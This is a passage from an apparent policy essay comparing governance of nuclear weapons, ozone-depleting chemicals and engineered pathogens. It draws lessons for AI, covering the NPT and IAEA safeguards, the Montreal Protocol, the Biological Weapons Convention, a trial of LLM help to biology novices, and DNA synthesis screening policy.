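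Whoever moved first would be exposed until the other side followed. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for secret ones. Even after full disarmament, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have promised not to learn how. Without the veto, the Soviet Union would also have had to trust a UN in which the United States could usually count on a majority.

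A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Others also attribute its failure to secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Perhaps no version would have succeeded, since the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

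### The bargain that passed

By the time President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, Britain and the Soviet Union also had bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to hand over. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they don't turn it into weapons, but it owns no mines or power stations. Some people now want an agency for AI that combines the same two roles.

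France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a device before 1 January 1967. These are the main promises:

| Article | What members promise |
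|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them. |
| II | All other members will not make, accept or otherwise acquire them. |
| III | These other members will let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. |
| IV | Every member may use nuclear energy peacefully. Those with the technology will share it, with the needs of developing countries in mind. |
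| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament. |
| X | A member may leave at three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. |

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This explains why the superpowers wanted the treaty, but other governments had their own reasons to join. It gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb, and Article IV let them renounce the bomb and still build reactors. This mattered a great deal in the 1960s, when many governments expected nuclear power to make them rich. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little by joining and could get real help with energy, medicine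 and farming.

Peaceful nuclear technology also brings a country closer to the bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope that fuels a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5% and a bomb about 90%, but reaching 5% takes more than half the work of reaching 90%. In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. Many developing countries inside the treaty complained that these rules broke the promise in Article IV. The group gave them more reason to complain in 2008, when it made an exception for India.

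### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the checks that the IAEA carries out under Article III. They begin with bookkeeping. A government declares all its nuclear material, and each plant records what comes in and what goes out. At intervals the operator counts what is there, and inspectors check the count:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg should have 510 kg left. If the count comes to 508 kg, either someone took 2 kg or a measurement was wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a 2 kg discrepancy would need explaining but wouldn't be enough for a weapon. Large plants are harder to check. One that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

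Inspectors therefore supplement the arithmetic with seals on containers and doors, which show whether anyone has opened them, and cameras, which record what happens between visits. During inspections they count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the plant's records.

These methods work well for material that a government has declared. Iraq was a member of the treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret weapons programme. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that adopt it report much more, including their uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and production of key equipment. Inspectors can visit places that the country hasn't declared as holding nuclear material, sometimes at a few hours' notice, and take swabs to find particles left by past nuclear work. But the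 protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021.

North Korea's case shows that inspectors can catch a violator without being able to stop it. In 1992, their samples revealed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN still doesn't recognise the withdrawal, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but this has made no difference to North Korea's arsenal. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers still have the veto that Baruch wanted to suspend.

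Even so, countries had never voluntarily given an international body this much access. Finke attributes their willingness to the belief that nuclear war was a real danger. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had carried at least a one-in-three chance of nuclear war.

### Has it worked?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

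NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. That probably overstates their role, because some countries never wanted the bomb, some couldn't afford it, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. But the treaty made restraint easier for all of them, because a government could see that its rivals were under inspection too. Without any such system, more states would very probably have nuclear weapons today.

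The record on disarmament is much weaker. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and about 90% of them were American or Russian. Much of the reduction came after the Cold War, helped by agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these agreements, New START, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases, but inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

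Russia offered to respect the limits for another year and accuses the United States of failing to take up the offer. The United States wants talks that include China, but China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. At the end of November, the president of the General Assembly said that, for the first time since 1972, no binding limits covered strategic arsenals, UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reported.

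### The failed conference of 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are supposed to review it every five years. They last agreed on a final document in 2010, and they failed for the third time in a row on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York.

The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a line saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected to the removal of an earlier passage about the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no agreement and did not put the text to the members.

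*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because a regional dispute has wrecked each of the last three. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) argues that blaming Iran for the failure hides how poor the draft had become. The drafting history supports Wan. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the text.

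According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the cuts included criticism of growing arsenals, a successor to New START, and any mention of "no first use" (a promise not to launch nuclear weapons first). References to North Korea's weapons were also cut, apparently to satisfy Russia. If everyone had accepted the final version, the nuclear powers would have had to do little more than talk. The treaty remains in force, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

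### Why critics call the bargain unequal

Under the treaty, five countries may keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament, but every other member had to give up the option of having them at once. Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, while the five decide how far to open their civilian plants to inspectors. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and no body can rule that a nuclear power has taken too long. The other members gave up their main leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. The 2026 draft at first included the principle that this extension didn't entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, but that line was removed too.

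Many countries have tried to change the terms through a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017. It outlaws the weapons for every member. It has 75 members, none of them nuclear-armed. According to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in early December 2026. The members called on those states to keep their weapons under full human control and warned against putting AI into the systems that command them. The treaty gives countries without nuclear weapons a common position, but it can't disarm a country that hasn't joined.

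The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms don't necessarily make it a bad deal for the countries that gave up more. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* explains that their restraint also protects them from one another. A country that left in protest at American or Russian arsenals might soon face a neighbour with a bomb, which helps explain why only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The attacks on Iran weakened this case for staying. Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, but it was still a member when two nuclear-armed states bombed sites under IAEA safeguards, while North Korea has not been attacked since it left and built its weapons.

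## Ozone-destroying chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It placed its first duties on the rich countries that used most of these chemicals, and those countries later paid poorer ones to limit their own use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, let five countries keep nuclear weapons that everyone else had to give up. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and people who think treaties can control dangerous technology cite it more than any other treaty.

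### A safe gas that turned out to be dangerous

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

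In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, worked out where all this gas was going. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until they reach the ozone layer, about 15 to 30 km above the ground. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. It absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Molina and Rowland predicted the following cycle:

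1. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. A loose oxygen atom collides with the result and sets the chlorine free: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine attacks another ozone molecule.

The chlorine comes out of each round unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction ties it up.

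In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported much greater ozone loss than models had predicted. Over the Survey's Halley station, the October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200 in little more than a decade (100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level). The models had left out the clouds that form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from harmless compounds, and the returning spring sunlight then sets off rapid ozone loss. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, keeps the cold air in place while this happens.

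### Agreeing before the proof was complete

Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer two months before Farman's paper appeared. At that point, the evidence came from theory and laboratory chemistry. According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, scientists did not report the loss Molina and Rowland had predicted in the upper stratosphere until the late 1980s. Official estimates of the danger had even been shrinking. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued CFC use to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it expected only 2% to 4%.

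A government that had waited for the estimates to settle might have concluded in 1984 that it didn't need to act. However, the Vienna Convention committed its members only to research, monitoring and further talks, and didn't limit any chemical. Some countries, including the United States, had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, where substitutes were easy to find. Governments accepted expensive limits only in September 1987, after they knew about the Antarctic hole but before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine. The ozone case therefore supports taking low-cost steps early and setting up a way to tighten them. It gives weaker support for heavy restrictions based on theory alone, and people remember it partly because the theory turned out to be right.

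Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have built its products on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought there would then have been an ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to understand it.

### How the protocol works

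The protocol limits what each country makes and what it uses. Its definition of use is a simple sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country can't meet its target by closing a factory and buying the same gas abroad. Feedstocks, the chemicals a factory uses up in making other chemicals, don't count as production. Negotiators thought this exception would hardly matter.

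The protocol's first schedule required rich countries only to freeze their use of the main CFCs in 1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol allows "adjustments", which tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers and bind every member without new ratification. If consensus fails, an adjustment needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Finke observes that no treaty he surveyed names a condition that would end its limits, and neither ozone agreement does.

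Three panels advise the protocol's members on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. They report at least every four years, which gives members a regular reason to reconsider the limits. According to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, hundreds of experts worked on the newest scientific assessment, with chairs from Britain, the United States and Rwanda. Outside reviewers read the drafts in April 2026, and a panel went through the summary in Geneva in July. The full report is due at the end of the year.

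Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol unless those countries show that they keep to the same limits. Members also agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from non-members. These restrictions would have been a minor nuisance if few countries had joined, but each new member took another market away from those that stayed out. A country could no longer count on profiting from everyone else's restraint, which changed the incentives in the race described earlier.

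### Paying for poorer countries

China and India still refused to join the protocol. They had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer, their people were only beginning to buy refrigerators, and the replacements for CFCs cost more. If both countries had used CFCs in their new refrigerators, they could have cancelled out much of the rich countries' cuts.

The protocol already let developing countries with low CFC use delay their obligations by ten years. In 1990 members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory that uses CFCs costs $3 million to build and one that doesn't costs $4 million, the Fund pays the $1 million difference. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee, and neither group can outvote the other. China joined the protocol in 1991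 and India in 1992.

India made CFCs as well as using them. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay it $82 million to close its production on this schedule:

| Year | Limit for developing countries | India's CFC production limit, tonnes (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Average of 1995–1997 | 22,600 |
| 2005 | Half of that | 11,300 |
| 2007 | 15% | 3,400 |
| 2010 | Zero | 0 |

This comes to about $3.60 per kilogram of yearly production that India gave up. The money arrived in yearly instalments, and auditors checked the factories' output, so India risked losing funding if it missed a target. It stopped production in 2008, more than a year early.

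Deadlines under the protocol can also slip. *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks* describes China's schedule for phasing out methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone. China had to freeze production and use in 2002, cut them by 20% by 2005 and stop in 2015, except for treating goods for shipment. It then obtained exemptions for ginger growers, which delayed the full phase-out until 2019. The exemptions were lawful, and the treaty might have had fewer members without such flexibility.

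### What the treaty achieved

Countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances by the 2022 assessment, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Gases already in the air take much longer to disappear. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has declined by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

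The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later estimate of the 2070s for the Antarctic hole.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. At its worst in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if atmospheric levels of ozone-destroying chemicals were still as high as in 2000.

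Researchers have to model a world without the treaty to estimate the harm it prevented. In 2009 a team led by Newman assumed that the use of ozone-destroying chemicals would have kept growing by 3% a year, and found that the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency credits the treaty with preventing about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These figures probably overstate the treaty's effect, because governments would surely have cut some of the chemicals without it as ozone disappeared and cancers multiplied. But even a small fraction of the modelled harm would far exceed the cost of the phase-out.

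Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties to the protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified it, and the WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. The parties used an existing ozone treaty, including its fund and delayed deadlines, to address a climate problem.

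### Leaks, lawful and otherwise

Countries report their own figures, and the protocol has no inspectors like those of the IAEA. Scientists can check the reports because the gases spread through the air and instruments on distant coasts detect them.

In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. Nobody has fully traced the rest of the rise, because many regions have no station close enough. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the monitoring network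 is shrinking, which is worrying given these gaps.

Some of the scientists who investigated CFC-11 have since drawn attention to legal leaks. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines the exception for feedstocks. Negotiators had assumed that 0.5% of the feedstock would leak and that production would fall. Reimann and colleagues estimate that 3.6% usually leaks, so 1,000 tonnes of production releases 36 tonnes instead of 5. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly to make replacements for HFCs, which the Kigali Amendment restricts, and partly to make a plastic used in electric car batteries.

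At this leakage rate, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2073, compared with 2066 if leakage were 0.5% and 2065 if there were none. Factories could therefore avoid nearly all of the delay by reducing leaks, without giving up the feedstocks. Ozone itself should recover sooner over most of the world, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone. The expected date for chlorine and bromine had already slipped before this study, from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes this partly to changes in the models and partly to emissions, including leaks from old equipment.

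Rockets are a newer problem for the ozone layer. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that ambitious growth in launches would reduce ozone by 0.29% over most of the world, about as much as the layer has been regaining each decade. With slower growth, the estimate is 0.17%, and the true effect could be zero.

### Would it work for other technologies?

Before the United States ratified the protocol, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. The agency put the benefits, mostly from cancer deaths avoided over many decades, at more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. The richest country therefore had little incentive to leave the work to others, which is the usual problem with public goods. Few dangers can be reduced at so low a cost relative to the benefits.

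A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont fought regulation in the 1970s but supported international limits from 1986. It had the laboratories to develop substitutes, which would sell for more, and a worldwide phase-out would stop competitors from undercutting it with cheap CFCs. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it thought regulation was no longer coming, and the limits did a lot to create the market for them. The treaty's success therefore did not depend on substitutes already existing, and governments that refuse to restrict a technology until a substitute is ready may wait a long time.

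The other advantages are harder to reproduce. A country that secretly kept nuclear weapons could threaten its neighbours, a much larger gain than the cheap foam a country got by cheating on CFCs. CFCs could also be detected because they escaped into the air, unlike a hidden bomb or an AI system on a private computer. The ozone damage built up over decades and is slowly healing, so governments had time to correct a weak first agreement. For a technology that could cause extinction in a single accident, the first agreement would have to be much stronger.

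The Montreal Protocol's aid to poorer countries looks relatively easy to copy. Developing countries now want aid and access in talks about AI, and the Protocol's Multilateral Fund shows that paying for cooperation can cost little compared with the harm it prevents. But the Fund's task was narrow, because manufacturers could calculate the cost of switching away from CFCs. Nobody could calculate as precisely what a country would lose by forgoing a technology that might transform its whole economy.

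### The record of treaties in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) helps show how typical the ozone treaty is. The team spent ten years looking for studies that measured the effects of treaties. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and found 24,096 records, of which 224 were quantitative evaluations of treaties. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

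Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects. Only treaties on trade and finance did so consistently. Treaties that worked did so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through long legal processes. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators could control that seemed likely to make treaties on the environment, human rights and similar subjects more effective.

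The Montreal Protocol fits the finding that treaties with enforcement tend to work better. It restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and members such as India received money only as they met their targets. The finding suggests that enforcement helps, but it doesn't prove that adding penalties would make a weak treaty effective. Governments accept strong enforcement most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties might have done better even without them.

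Researchers usually judge a treaty by comparing members with non-members, or the same countries before and after they join. This method is hard to apply to the treaties that matter most for existential risk. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no non-members left to compare, but researchers can still measure the ozone-destroying gases in the air. A treaty to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened would have no such measure, and a century without the catastrophe might be due to the treaty or to luck.

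## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing microbe built or altered in a laboratory. Unlike a bomb or a CFC, it can multiply after it escapes, so one small mistake could have worldwide effects. Ord and the tournament's experts ranked engineered pathogens second to AI among the named dangers, though the superforecasters didn't. States banned biological weapons half a century ago but never agreed on how to check compliance.

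### Why the danger may be growing

Laboratories can make DNA by joining its chemical letters, known as bases, in any order a customer wants. A finished gene cost roughly ten dollars a base around 2000 and now costs ten cents or less. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, cancer drugs and hardier crops, but it can also be misused. In 2002 American scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment.

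Pathogens can escape by accident. The last known death from smallpox was in Birmingham in 1978, a year after the last natural case, and the virus almost certainly came from a university laboratory. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Such leaks are not uncommon, according to a BMJ history listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

Even a very small risk adds up across many laboratories. Suppose that 60 laboratories work on dangerous pathogens and each has a 0.2% chance of an escape in any year. The chance of at least one escape is then:

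1 − 0.998^60 ≈ 11% a year, or about 70% over ten years

These numbers are only illustrative, and most escapes infect few people or none. The danger comes from work on pathogens that spread easily between people, especially if researchers have made them more contagious. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US government restricted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research of this kind. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

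Deliberate attacks have been rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to make a working biological weapon in the early 1990s. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. These cases suggest that skill has been an obstacle, and that insiders who already have it may be more dangerous than amateurs. Killing everyone would be far harder, as Thorstad argues, but a pathogen could cause a global catastrophe even if it fell well short of that.

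### Can AI make up for a lack of skill?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer written questions about virology better than many experts, but that doesn't show that they can help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether they can in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

 

The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each person worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters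 that normally block dangerous answers.

The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, not a meaningful difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

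With only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results of the main test are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large effect from these models therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

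The reasons the beginners failed matter more for the future than their score, and bad advice from the models seems to have been one of them. The models often gave wrong answers in the second of the central tasks, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Better chatbots might change little if clumsiness were the main problem, but they could help if it was bad advice. Newer models may give better advice, so a result from mid-2025 should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

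The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help someone with training. But it gave beginners a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. AI may also help defenders, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that this possibility deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly every country has joined. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents, and may not help anyone else get these weapons.

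The convention bans germs based on their purpose instead of listing particular ones, so it covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. The focus on purpose also makes the convention hard to enforce, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. Inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions, as with the uranium plants of 1946.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and ask where a missing kilogram went. That method fails for microbes because they multiply. One bacterium that divides every hour becomes more than 16 million in a day, so a laboratory could give up nearly all its stock and soon have as much as before.

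The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive checks, and the United States had already given up its own biological weapons, which its generals considered of little military use. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto a response. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

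Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the American delegation rejected it, arguing that the checks wouldn't catch countries that cheated and could expose companies' trade secrets and the United States' biological defences. That December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without a final document.

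The first American objection was serious, since a clean report on a guilty country might be worse than no report. But UN inspectors in Iraq showed in the 1990s that checks can work. They found that the country had bought far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a weapons programme. However, the Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers after a war, and few governments would voluntarily accept such inspections.

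In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening it. *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, an American government statement carried by EIN Presswire, lists verification, advances in science and international cooperation among the group's subjects. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 it failed to agree on a package that would have created one body to advise on science and another to organise cooperation. Its final deadline is the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

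US President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI for verification. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Nass welcomed this as a return to negotiations after about 25 years. AI might help analysts spot suspicious patterns in trade or research, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to enter a laboratory, and the convention still had no inspectors at the end of 2026.

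Cooperation is on the agenda because Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries say that richer members have neglected this promise and that export controls on biological equipment break it. Richer countries answer that the controls prevent the spread of weapons, which the convention also requires. The dispute closely resembles the one over Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dispute over Article X also affects verification, because governments that expect little help from the convention have less reason to let inspectors in.

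### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order without waiting for a treaty. A company compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes DNA screening as useful but largely voluntary. His company screens its customers, and many of its competitors belong to a consortium with a shared protocol. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can win business from one that doesn't. This is another weakest-link problem, because a buyer turned away by one company can order from another that doesn't screen.

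In 2024 the US government told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screened orders. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the rules. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

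According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now test the screening systems. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

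| Who | What the American policy requires |
|---|---|
| Laboratories with federal life-science funding | Must buy from certified suppliers |
| Suppliers that want to sell to them | Must meet the screening standards and keep records |
| Privately funded laboratories and individuals | Nothing |
| Suppliers with only private customers | Nothing, so screening remains voluntary |

Biosecurity specialists have welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spent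 on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

Screening technology will also need to improve, because a database of known threats works less well if AI can design dangerous sequences that look unfamiliar. This is one of Gammack's reasons for wanting his own industry regulated. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in calling for compulsory screening, in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Such rules can be worthwhile even if established companies gain from the burden on cheaper rivals, as DuPont did with restrictions on CFCs.

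A Senate bill would extend the duty to all suppliers of synthetic genes, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains, and the House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November. Even if one passes, it can't bind a company with no American business. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might adopt American standards anyway to keep access to the market. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol in a similar way, but the effect would be weaker here because a supplier could serve customers elsewhere.

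### Who gets the vaccine?

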